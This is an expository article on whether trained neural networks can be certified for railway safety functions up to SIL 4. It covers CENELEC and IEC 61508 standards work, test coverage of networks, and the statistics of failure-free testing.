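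The main clarification is that the table covers the architecture of software functions that run in the finished system. It does not apply directly to support tools or to the production of source code and application data. The NR mark therefore does not apply to using an AI tool to draft test cases, though the standard's separate rules for tools still do.

The new explanatory text also outlines what a developer would have to do to use machine learning in a function with a SIL. Both the program that contains the model and the algorithm that trains it would have to meet the standard's requirements for that level. The software of the computer that runs the trained network would probably have to meet them too. These requirements don't cover what the network has learned, so the developer would need further techniques to ensure the integrity of the training and its result.

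CENELEC lists four challenges, concerning training data, verification, validation and deliberately misleading inputs. It judges that nobody can yet be confident of solving them with existing techniques or those under development. This judgement explains the NR mark better than the mark's brief definition does. Unless the challenges are solved, the safety case would be incomplete even if all the conventional code around the network were perfect.

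CENELEC's members had until 26 June 2026 to respond to the draft. iTeh Standards lists 25 April 2027 as the publication date, and the text could change before then. But if the amendment keeps to its stated purpose, waiting for it won't help anyone developing a neural network for a SIL 4 train function.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies AI by its use and by how well existing methods can establish that it is safe, rather than giving all AI the same negative rating. As a technical report, it offers information and sets no requirements.

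There are six usage levels, illustrated here with a driverless train:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, can make decisions automatically | A network detects a person on the track and triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, cannot make such decisions | A network reports a dirty camera lens to maintenance staff |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write the braking program |
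| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | An AI tool helps to write a program that displays warnings to staff |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A network drives the train, and its mistakes affect how often ETCS has to brake |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network counts free seats on a separate computer |

The technology class depends on the methods available. For class I, developers can work entirely with the existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, but they are known and sufficient for the necessary risk reduction. For class III, no sufficient methods are known.

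A class applies to one element of a system, and a single component can contain elements of different classes. In the network that detects people, the C++ libraries that carry out the multiplications are ordinary software that engineers can review, so they belong to class I. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

A developer combines the class with the usage level to find out what to do:

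| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements suited to the use | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

Level D is the same for every class because the train's safety then depends on the isolation, which engineers can check by ordinary means. It is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning in service.

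The network that triggers the brakes is at level A1. If its model is in class II, the developer applies the existing standards and adds measures from the report's chapters on testing, system architecture and the development process. If the model is in class III, the developer has no recognised way to proceed, even though the function's SIL is the same.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the model belongs in class II or class III, and the classification gives little guidance on how to decide. Class II requires methods good enough for "the necessary risk reduction", which is far greater for a SIL 4 function than for a SIL 1 function. The same network, with the same test results, could therefore be class II in one system and class III in another. It could also move into class II if it only gave extra warnings to a driver who remained responsible for stopping the train, because safety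 would then depend on it much less. For railway functions with a SIL, CENELEC's doubts about existing and future techniques come close to the definition of class III.

The two German experts criticised this part of the scheme in their article for KAN, while the report was still a draft. They object that the classes reflect compliance with safety standards rather than features of the technology, even though the report was written because those standards lack provisions for AI. They also point out that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the application is as a whole. Their criticism is fair, because someone can assign a class with confidence only after working out whether the available evidence is sufficient, which is the question an assessor already has to answer. But the scheme does separate the learned part of a component from its ordinary code, which a single NR mark for all AI does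 not do.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC has adopted these classes for the third edition of IEC 61508 and calls them "software technology classes". The scope clause in the 2025 draft of Part 1 covers class I software, as well as class II software if it also meets additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440.

Class III software appears not in that clause but only in a note, which allows the concept of a SIL to be applied to the hardware that runs software of any class. IEC thus treats the processor separately from the software it runs. If a manufacturer showed that a chip meets the hardware requirements for a high SIL, this would not be evidence that a network running on it recognises people reliably.

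The draft of Part 3, on software, conflicts with Part 1. Its scope clause includes classes I, II and III, and IEC mentions TS 22440 there only as a source of further details. If class III means software for which nobody knows adequate methods, it is hard to see how a developer could successfully apply the standard to it. The mismatch may be an editing error. Part 1 refers readers to three clauses of Part 4 for the definitions of the classes, but the last of these, in IEC's draft, is about checking the output of software tools. Part 1's wording on the classes is more careful and probably closer to what the committee intended.

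The vote on the final text closed on 13 November 2026. In the middle of that month, IEC still listed Parts 1, 3 and 7 as in development. *Standards Development*, a page by the 61508 Association, whose members help to revise the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition and its entry on AI remain current. The summary of changes in the final Part 1 still includes the clarification about AI as a software technology class.

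It is less certain what happened to the old entry on fault correction. In 2024, TR 5469 described it and the entry on dynamic reconfiguration as under review, but the summaries of changes for the final versions of Parts 3 and 7 mention neither. In the foreword to the 2025 draft of Part 3, IEC states that all requirements on the use of AI are limited to references in the scope clause, which an NR mark against AI in general would contradict. If that statement still holds, IEC has either removed the entry, in which case the row should read "Not Used", or kept it as a remark about fault correction alone. Either way, the broad reading would have no support in the new edition.

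The new edition would replace a doubtful NR mark with the condition that the network be in class II and meet the additional requirements. This change would not make a trained network acceptable at SIL 4, and railway developers would still have to justify departing from CENELEC's entry.

### The specification that is meant to fill the gap

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in three parts, is meant to set the additional requirements, which a technical report cannot do. The joint working group responsible for it includes AI experts from one committee and functional safety experts from the committee that maintains IEC 61508.

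It covers three uses of AI: within a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function keeps safe, and as a tool for designing, developing and verifying safety functions. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the series applies to all types of AI unless stated otherwise, covers machine learning in detail and considers how security threats can affect safety. Developers are meant to use it alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to the Part 3 project page of DIN, the German standards body. Even if a network met the specification, the system containing it would therefore still have to satisfy IEC 61508 as a whole.

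Part 3 will contain worked examples. According to its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, national bodies could comment on the committee draft until 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early version whose technical content can still change, so the specification may not be complete when the new edition of IEC 61508 appears. Developers of class II software would then have a standard that applies only together with an unfinished document.

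Even a finished specification would not necessarily make certification to SIL 4 possible. BSI describes the aims of the series in general terms, such as explaining the risks of AI and presenting methods to reduce them. Its description does not specify what failure rates a network would have to achieve, how much testing it would need or the highest SIL allowed for class II software.

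## Why a trained network cannot supply the usual software evidence

The safety argument for ordinary signalling software is that its rules are complete, correctly coded and correctly executed, so the software does what it should. In *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at EPSF, the French rail safety authority, explain why this is not enough for a trained network. A network's results also depend on parameters that no designer chose, so it can fail to detect a person on the track even when its program does every calculation correctly.

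*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) identifies traceability, coverage and verification issues in applying DO-178C, the main software standard in aviation, to machine learning. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) applies all three to trains. The issues concern only the trained component. The operating system, camera drivers and braking logic around it are ordinary software, and their developers can supply the usual evidence.

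### Examples in place of a specification

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, consider how to specify pedestrian recognition. Developers can write a partial specification, such as a rule that no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, and use it to reject some false alarms. But people learn a category such as "pedestrian" partly from examples, and nobody has a list of rules that picks out everyone who might be on a railway line, whether crouching, carrying a ladder or half hidden by a signal post. The specification is incomplete because of the nature of the task, so more careful work on the requirements will not complete it.

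Training data fill the gap, but imperfectly. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from Airbus, the French railway SNCF and other companies, distinguish three errors that learning can introduce. For a network that must recognise a signal showing "proceed", they would be:

- Approximation error: the chosen type of network cannot reproduce the exact boundary between "proceed" and all other signals.
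- Estimation error: the training images are only a sample and may contain, say, too few signals against a low sun.
- Optimisation error: the training procedure settles on parameters that are not the best ones for those images.

Only the estimation error resembles a gap in a written specification. More training images can reduce this error, but they do not make the chosen type of network better suited to the task or guarantee that training finds the best parameters.

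CENELEC's draft amendment, as reproduced by iTeh Standards, lists complete and accurate training data as one of four challenges. The data must include enough cases that the train is sufficiently unlikely to meet a situation they do not represent. This is hard because dangerous situations are often rare, as Salay and colleagues point out. If one image in 100,000 shows a person lying between the rails, a perfectly representative collection of a million images contains ten such images.

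One substitute for the missing specification is a set of data requirements, which list what the images must show, such as distances, weather, lighting and clothing. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a case study of a network that reads airport signs, treats the data sets themselves as software requirements. Its developers wrote a tool that links the elements of a data set to the data requirements they meet, and a chart shows how well the data cover each requirement. Reviewers checked samples of the links. An assessor can confirm that the images include dusk and rain, and in what numbers, but the method cannot reveal a condition that is missing from the requirements.

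The way the train responds to the network's output can also reduce what developers have to specify. In an example from Boucault and colleagues, a detector reports one of six results: no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train makes an emergency stop for any of the four solid obstacles, but for smoke it accelerates to the permitted speed to get clear of a possible fire. Of the 30 ways to mistake one result for another, 12 confuse one solid obstacle with another, and the train still stops. But mistaking a rock for smoke would make it accelerate towards the rock. The developers therefore need evidence about the dangerous confusions rather than about accuracy in general, and they can identify those confusions only by analysing the whole system.

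### Tracing and reviewing the parameters

Engineers can trace a line of ordinary code to its requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practically impossible for a network's parameters, because people cannot tell by inspection what each one does. In their account, this traceability issue leads to a verification issue, since reviewers cannot judge whether requirements are accurate and consistent when they take the form of millions of numbers.

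Dmitriev and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a trained network can meet every objective of the aviation standard DO-178C at DAL D, the second-lowest level. They treat the network as a set of low-level requirements, meaning requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from directly. The code can then be traced to the network, although the network still cannot be traced to "detect people". That gap does not prevent compliance at DAL D, where DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements. Their reasoning is sound, but it does not extend to DAL C and above, where the standard requires the evidence that a network lacks.

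Tests can replace some of the reviewing. A supplement to DO-178C lets developers run a model on test cases as evidence for most of the objectives on low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that developers could do the same with a network, provided they also verify the test data, but that this does not solve the traceability and coverage issues.

Thomas and Conrad propose dividing the ODD into many small, precisely described parts, called micro-ODDs, to narrow the gap between the requirement "detect people" and the network's parameters. One might cover a standing adult 200 to 300 metres away on straight single track, at dusk and in light rain. Each micro-ODD would have its own requirement, training images and tests, so an assessor could trace the requirement to the images and test results. This would satisfy the demand that every requirement be tested. But the number of micro-ODDs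 grows quickly with the number of conditions. Six conditions with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and within each one the developers still cannot write rules for what a person looks like.

Thomas and Conrad also suggest using explanation methods, which estimate how much each part of an image or network contributed to a result. Developers could use them to find the neurons (the small units of calculation in a network) that help meet the requirement for a given micro-ODD. Thomas and Conrad expect this to solve the traceability issue "at least partially". Even if it works, the link between requirement and implementation would be weaker than in ordinary software, because the explanation would show which neurons were active for the images examined, whereas a line of code applies its rule to every input.

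### One test that executes every line

Structural coverage helps testers of ordinary software because unexecuted code is a warning. Either the tests are incomplete, or the program contains something nobody asked for. A toy network shows why the warning never comes when the behaviour is in the parameters. The network decides whether something stands out from the track bed. Its inputs are a, the brightness of a patch of the image, and b, the brightness of the surroundings, each from 0 for black to 1 for white. It has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and the whole program is:

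h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

y = w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂

brake if y > 0.3

The first neuron responds to patches brighter than their surroundings and the second to darker ones. If both parameters, w₁ and w₂, equal 1, then y is the contrast, and the train brakes for people in either light or dark clothing. Suppose instead that everyone in the training images wore a bright jacket, and training produced w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

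| Test | a | b | h₁ | h₂ | y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright jacket, dark track bed | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | Brakes, correct |
| Empty track, nearly uniform | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Does not brake, correct |
| Dark coat, snow | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | Does not brake, dangerous |

The test with the bright jacket alone executes every line. Together with the empty-track test, it also produces both outcomes of each "max" and of the final comparison, so branch coverage is complete. Both tests pass, but the fault remains. A correctly trained network would have the same coverage, since the code is identical and only w₂ differs.

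A reviewer would notice the zero here at once, but in a network with millions of parameters, a reviewer could not find the fault by looking at any single value. Measuring test coverage by paths instead of lines does not help much either. If each neuron can be on or off, a network with 1,000 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) patterns, and no test programme could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

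Real networks behave like the toy in this respect. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code in all the networks it examined. Nobody knows what a set of tests has covered, because the structure that matters is not in the code. This creates the challenge CENELEC identifies in verifying the trained software.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

*DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The same ten inputs that executed all the code never activated more than 34% of the neurons. For three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the figure was between 0.3% and 1.5%. Neuron coverage is harder to satisfy than code coverage, but that does not make it a good measure of whether the tests would find a fault.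 In the toy network, the bright jacket activates h₁ and the empty track activates h₂, so these two tests reach 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of zero without revealing the problem with dark coats.

Experiments with real networks have mostly been discouraging. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reviews 19 empirical studies published up to May 2025. One found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the error rate on natural images. In another, researchers varied the share of deliberately misleading images in a test set of fixed size, and measures based on neuron outputs did not follow the number of errors. Studies of robustness, a network's tolerance of small changes to its input, found at best weak correlations with coverage.

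Newer coverage measures also have problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading measure from 2023 that uses the spread of the neurons' outputs instead of an on/off threshold. If two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so a larger test set appears to cover less. To avoid this, the measure counts a test only if it raises the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to tell when they have done enough.

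*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise. The measures did better at recognising varied test sets, tracking how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations. Language models are not obstacle detectors, but the result agrees with the earlier work on images, where coverage could also show that a test set was varied but gave little indication of whether it exposed errors.

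A better coverage measure might not solve the problem. According to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), high neuron coverage implies that the tests include many of the features the network learned in training. This may only mean that the training and test images share the same biases. If a network never learned to recognise people in wheelchairs, it may have no neuron for them, so tests that leave them out could still reach high coverage. Structural coverage of ordinary software cannot find missing code either, but a tester can check that code against the written requirements.

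### Static analysis and changes

Static analysis tools can check a network's program for division by zero or access to the wrong part of memory. They would find nothing wrong with the toy network, since w₂ = 0 is a perfectly valid number. CENELEC's working group holds that static analysis cannot make up for the unknown test coverage, because the structure of trained software is not open to analysis. (Some tools can prove limited mathematical properties of a network, which is a different kind of evidence.)

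Developers would still face this difficulty if they declared the network's parameters to be configuration data. DO-178C allows separate parameter files, but developers must then verify all the behaviour that results from their contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for a small table but impossible for a large network.

Change control applies to a trained network better than the other items do. Developers can number, archive and protect versions of a network, its training data and its training program as they do code, and Dmitriev and colleagues believe a network can meet these objectives at any aviation level. If the developers also freeze the network and the train records the network's input, investigators can reproduce what the network did before an accident, as EPSF's specialists want.

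With a trained network, developers lose the ability to limit the consequences of a change. In ordinary software, an engineer who corrects the braking curve can show which modules use it and repeat the tests for those. Salay and colleagues warn that even a slightly different training set can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily, and that training twice on the same data may give different results. Suppose developers add 5,000 images of dark coats and retrain. The network may now detect dark coats but be worse at detecting cyclists, and developers could not tell this from the list of changed parameters. The safe course is to repeat all the tests, which makes each correction expensive.

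The network can also become outdated without changing. Boucault and colleagues mention ageing cameras, a different windscreen tint and a new housing for signal lamps. They ask whether the network's certificate would need periodic review, which goes further than the usual rule that a supplier reassesses software when someone changes it.

### Whether the network learned the right thing

Validation is another of CENELEC's challenges. Developers use machine learning because a network can generalise to cases nobody defined beforehand, but this also makes it hard for a validator to check whether the network "has learned the correct function". Suppose most people in the training images were standing at level crossings. The network might learn to react to the road markings instead of the people. It would then pass tests on images from the same collection but fail when someone walks along open track.

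The draft's remaining challenge combines adversarial attacks with missing causality. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make the network give a wrong answer. Attackers with access to the network can calculate the change from its parameters. Missing causality means that a network relies on whatever accompanied the right answer in training, such as the road markings, whether or not it has anything to do with a person being there. Without a causal reason for the network's answers, an assessor has little basis for expecting them to stay correct when the surroundings change.

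Researchers have paid a great deal of attention to adversarial inputs, perhaps too much from the point of view of functional safety, since trains encounter fog far more often than sabotage with specially printed patterns. Kim and colleagues argue that correct behaviour in the vast majority of ordinary and borderline cases is at least as important as resistance to manipulation.

Explanation methods can expose some false associations. If a heat map of the image shows that the result depended mainly on the road markings, the developers know what to fix. A map that highlights the person is weaker evidence, since it does not show what the network will do with the next image. EPSF's specialists say it is still an open question how to show that a network's output depends on the right characteristics of the input.

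Out-of-distribution detection deals with unfamiliar images while the train is running. A monitor compares each new image, or the neuron activity it causes, with the training data and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. The train could then slow down or stop. Such monitoring is part of the safety argument in safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains.

Research on testing gives this idea some support. The 2025 survey describes "surprise" measures, which calculate how far the neuron activity for a test image is from the activity seen in training. In one study they correlated with errors where ordinary neuron coverage did not, and in another the best of them was better at placing error-causing images early in the test order. But a measure that ranks images well can still miss dangerous ones. For a safety case, developers would need to know what share of dangerous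 errors the monitor catches and how often it stops the train unnecessarily. The monitor also offers little protection against mistakes on familiar images. A man in a dark coat against a dark embankment may look much like the thousands of empty embankments in the training data.

### How much of the car standard carried over

In 2017 Salay and colleagues counted how many of the software methods in ISO 26262 still apply to machine learning. The standard's software part specified 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual software units, the level at which they thought machine learning acceptable. About 40% of those 34 did not apply to a trained component at all. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a network. Others, such as the walk-through, in which people read a design together step by step, needed adapting.

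The remaining techniques carried over unchanged, mostly because they treat the component as a closed box. Testers can try values at the limits of the input range without knowing what is inside. They can also inject faults, for example by cutting connections in the network. Most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over applied at the lower ASILs, so the count is less encouraging for the most dangerous functions.

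These figures count the techniques that apply in the 2011 edition but don't measure how much confidence each provides. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through the software requirements one by one, adapting them and proposing new ones to fill gaps. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers published from 2015 to 2020 and concluded that no certification method for machine-learning software yet existed.

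The car industry has since written much of the missing guidance. Automotive SPICE, its framework for assessing development processes, added machine-learning processes in 2023, and ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles, followed in 2024. Developers no longer have to work out for themselves which activities to document, but some technical gaps remain. In 2025, Thomas and Conrad still knew of no generally accepted way to assess a network's structural coverage.

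### What the component can achieve alone

The safe.trAIn project has tried to combine the substitutes in one argument. Its method, described in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), starts from a list of known concerns about AI, such as unrepresentative data. For each concern, the developers explain why it matters for the application, set goals, turn the goals into verifiable requirements and collect evidence for each one. The paper demonstrates the method on a network that marks the track pixels in a camera image. An assessor can follow such an argument and see what is missing, but its strength still depends on the individual measurements and on whether the list of concerns is complete.

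Thomas and Conrad estimate what level a developer could reach with micro-ODDs, tests for each of them, explanation methods and controls on the quality of the training data. For the component alone, they expect a level similar to QM in cars or Basic Integrity on railways, both below the lowest safety integrity level. With suitable measures and enough rigour, the component "might already achieve an initial level of safety integrity", presumably SIL 1.

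This is the judgement of two specialists, not the result of an assessment, and it concerns how rigorously the component was developed rather than the SIL of a function. The estimate is still useful because Thomas and Conrad are trying to make driverless trains possible and have no obvious reason to be pessimistic. They do not suggest that better documentation or more explanation would raise the component to SIL 4. They consider the achievable levels too low for most safety-critical uses and rely on the rest of the system to compensate for the network's remaining errors.

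## How much testing a SIL 4 failure rate would take

A developer who cannot explain a network to an assessor could still measure how often it fails. If an obstacle detector ran for long enough without missing anyone, its inner workings might matter less. How much that evidence would count depends largely on whether a misclassification counts as a hardware failure, because IEC 61508 applies failure-rate targets to hardware failures and development rules to all others.

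### Random or systematic

Braband and Schäbe propose counting a network's errors toward the allowed rate of random failures, based on a comparison with statistics. Training fits a model to a sample, much as a statistician fits a line to points, so the fitted parameters have some random spread and the resulting decisions have some probability of error. In their view, the network's behaviour therefore needs to be predictable only statistically.

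However, a frozen network's mistakes are systematic by the definitions in IEC 61508. Chance affects which images are chosen for training, but that choice is made before the train runs.

A systematic failure can still have a rate, because its triggers arise at random. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this point in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), Ladkin and Littlewood add that software inherits a reliability requirement from the safety function it serves. They find it odd that IEC 61508 doesn't require developers to demonstrate this reliability, and they know of very few cases in which anyone has done so adequately.

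According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, although Part 7 states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Ladkin (2016), in a talk also called *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, asks his audience to imagine riding in a mine lift with software-controlled safety equipment. In one version, the engineer says the software has run for fifteen years without failing. In the other, the old software had the same record but lacked the documents IEC 61508 requires, so the engineers rewrote it. The new program has perfect documentation, but this is its first trip. Most people would probably prefer the first lift.

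A misclassification has a systematic cause but a measurable rate in use. It is reasonable to count that rate against the function's target, but riskier to include it in the hardware budget, because misclassifications lack two properties that engineers usually expect of hardware failures. First, chip failures on different trains are normally largely independent, whereas two trains with the same network will miss the same man in the same light. Second, a chip's failure rate changes little between railway lines with similar temperatures and voltages, but a network's rate can change with the scenery. Even an excellent rate would not meet the separate requirement for systematic capability.

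### Hours and demands without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of getting through t hours without one is e^(−λt). A system with a rate of λ or worse therefore passes a failure-free test of t hours with at most this probability. If the tester wants confidence C that such a system would have failed, e^(−λt) must equal 1 − C, so the test has to last

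t = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ

The numerator is 3.0 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. For a function that works on demand, with failure probability p, the same reasoning gives approximately −ln(1 − C) ÷ p demands. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, arrives at these figures for the upper limit of each SIL band:

| SIL | Failures per hour below | Hours, 95% | Hours, 99% | PFD below | Demands, 95% | Demands, 99% |
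|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 46 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ | 10⁻² | 300 | 460 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 |

A railway with 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need 60 years to collect the 3 × 10⁸ hours for SIL 4. The figures for functions that act only on demand look far more manageable. Ladkin's example of a function that engineers can evaluate statistically is the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Operators expect to need it less than once a year, and it might have to work 999 times in 1,000. About 3,000 realistic test demands would be enough to show this at 95% confidence.

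Published test times for the same SIL can differ by a factor of ten, depending on which limit of the failure-rate band is used. Annex D of IEC 61508-7, which tabulates the operating history required, uses the lower limit. For SIL 2 that limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, from Analog Devices, gives 30 million hours at 95% confidence rather than 3 million. The same rule gives 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁹ for SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe print 3 × 10⁶ and 3 × 10⁸. Those two figures differ by a factor of 100, but they should differ by 1,000, as the permitted failure rates do. Braband and Schäbe seem to have used the lower limit for SIL 1 and the upper limit for SIL 4.

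Analog Devices suggests that the stricter convention may exist because a component is only one part of a safety function and should use perhaps a tenth of the function's allowed failure rate. This precaution is sensible for a network that shares a SIL 4 function with cameras, computers and brakes, but it would raise the railway's testing time from 60 years to 600.

Car makers have an easier test because ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which lowers the numerator from 3.0 to 1.2. A single failure during the test raises the numerator from 3.0 to 4.7 at 95% confidence, if the tester continues. Some engineers consider any systematic failure unacceptable and would correct it and restart the test from zero.

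The test can also reject good systems. A system whose true failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁸ per hour has only a 5% chance of running for 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, nearly 30 times lower than the rate the test supports.

### The argument of 1993

Butler and Finelli started from an aviation requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for the first failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Testing would be easier for a railway, because it can fit a detector to every train and the SIL 4 limit is a hundred times less strict than their target.

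Reliability growth models extrapolate from the improvement in a program as each fault is found and corrected. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program from an earlier experiment, whose failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the aviation target, and testers would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug alone. These estimates hold only if the trend continues far beyond the data.

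The other classic paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also from 1993, explains why the returns from testing diminish. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In the command and control system the paper analyses, the total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was about 70 times. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

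Most reliability growth models assume that every correction works, but a bad correction can make a program worse by any amount. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except to run the corrected program for a long time without failure. Their argument is stronger for a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour on images unrelated to the fault. A developer who retrains after each missed pedestrian therefore has no sound basis for adding the test hours from before retraining to those from after it.

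### What prior evidence can add

A confidence level of 95% is easy to misread. It does not mean that the rate is low enough with a probability of 95%, only that a worse system would have failed the test at least 95 times in 100. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which does give a probability for the system itself but needs a belief to start from. They describe the belief about λ by a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

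R(t) = [(b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

For an observer who starts from a particular kind of complete ignorance, the chance that a system will run for another t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without failure, is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. To have an even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours, the observer must first see the system run for 10⁹ hours without failure.

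Prior belief can take the place of testing, but it has to be very strong. If a = 1, the median time to failure is b + t₀, so a test adds only its own length to the median the observer already believed. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who needs a median of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

An obvious basis for such a belief is a good record with the same development method. If n earlier projects all succeeded and the observer knew nothing beforehand, the expected probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes give 92%. "Success" here means that each earlier product really had the required reliability, which few developers have measured. The formula can't support such a belief about trained networks until there is a first SIL 4 success to count.

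Conservative Bayesian methods require less of the assessor. Instead of a complete distribution, the assessor states only the part of the belief that they can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about the rest. Ladkin and Littlewood mention work that combines operating history with evidence that a program has no faults at all. The idea is simple to work out. Let p be the assessor's probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and λ the rate it must not exceed. The worst assumption about the remaining 1 − p is that the true rate lies just above λ, because a much worse system would probably have failed already. After t hours without failure, the probability that the rate is too high is then at most

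(1 − p)e^(−λt) ÷ [p + (1 − p)e^(−λt)]

This falls to 5% when λt = ln[19(1 − p) ÷ p]. For the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour:

| Prior probability of no dangerous faults | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 × 10⁸ |
| 10% | 5.1 × 10⁸ |
| 50% | 2.9 × 10⁸ |
| 90% | 7.5 × 10⁷ |
| 95% | None |

If p is 90%, the railway with 1,000 trains would need 15 years instead of 60. This could help a program like the one on Paris line 14, where mathematical proof gives people reason to believe there are no dangerous faults. It helps a neural network much less, because developers have usually measured its errors on test images, so p is close to zero.

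The assessor might instead hold a weaker belief, such as that the rate is probably below 10⁻⁸ per hour. In the worst case, testing would not strengthen this belief, because the possible rates could all lie just below or just above the limit, and no feasible number of failure-free hours could distinguish the two.

### A two-class example from SIL 1 to SIL 4

Braband and Schäbe illustrate their budget with a classifier so simple that they can calculate everything. It sorts objects into two classes by a single number. To put it in railway terms, suppose that images of people tend to produce low scores and images of empty track high ones, and that the train brakes if the score is at or below a threshold z. The scores for people follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. A dangerous error occurs when a person scores above z, and its probability is

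α = 1 − Φ((z − m) ÷ σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The developer knows m and σ only from a sample, so the calculation uses a pessimistic bound for each. Each bound has a probability γ of not being pessimistic enough, and α + 2γ has to fit within the algorithm's budget.

Braband and Schäbe choose the numbers for SIL 1 and leave SIL 4 as an exercise. The table keeps their proportions and shows how far above the average score for people the threshold must lie, in standard deviations:

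| | SIL 1 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for the algorithm, per demand | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| α | 0.025 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| γ | 0.0125 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Threshold if m and σ are known | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Threshold with 100 sample images of people | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| Threshold with 10,000 sample images of people | 2.0 | 4.2 |

Assuming a normal distribution, 10,000 images are more than enough for SIL 4, because the threshold only has to move about twice as far to cut the error probability by a factor of 1,000. The scores for empty track must also lie further away, or the train will keep stopping unnecessarily. Without the assumption of a normal distribution, the developer would have to test the error rate directly. At the confidence that γ implies, this would take about 450,000 images of people without a single miss.

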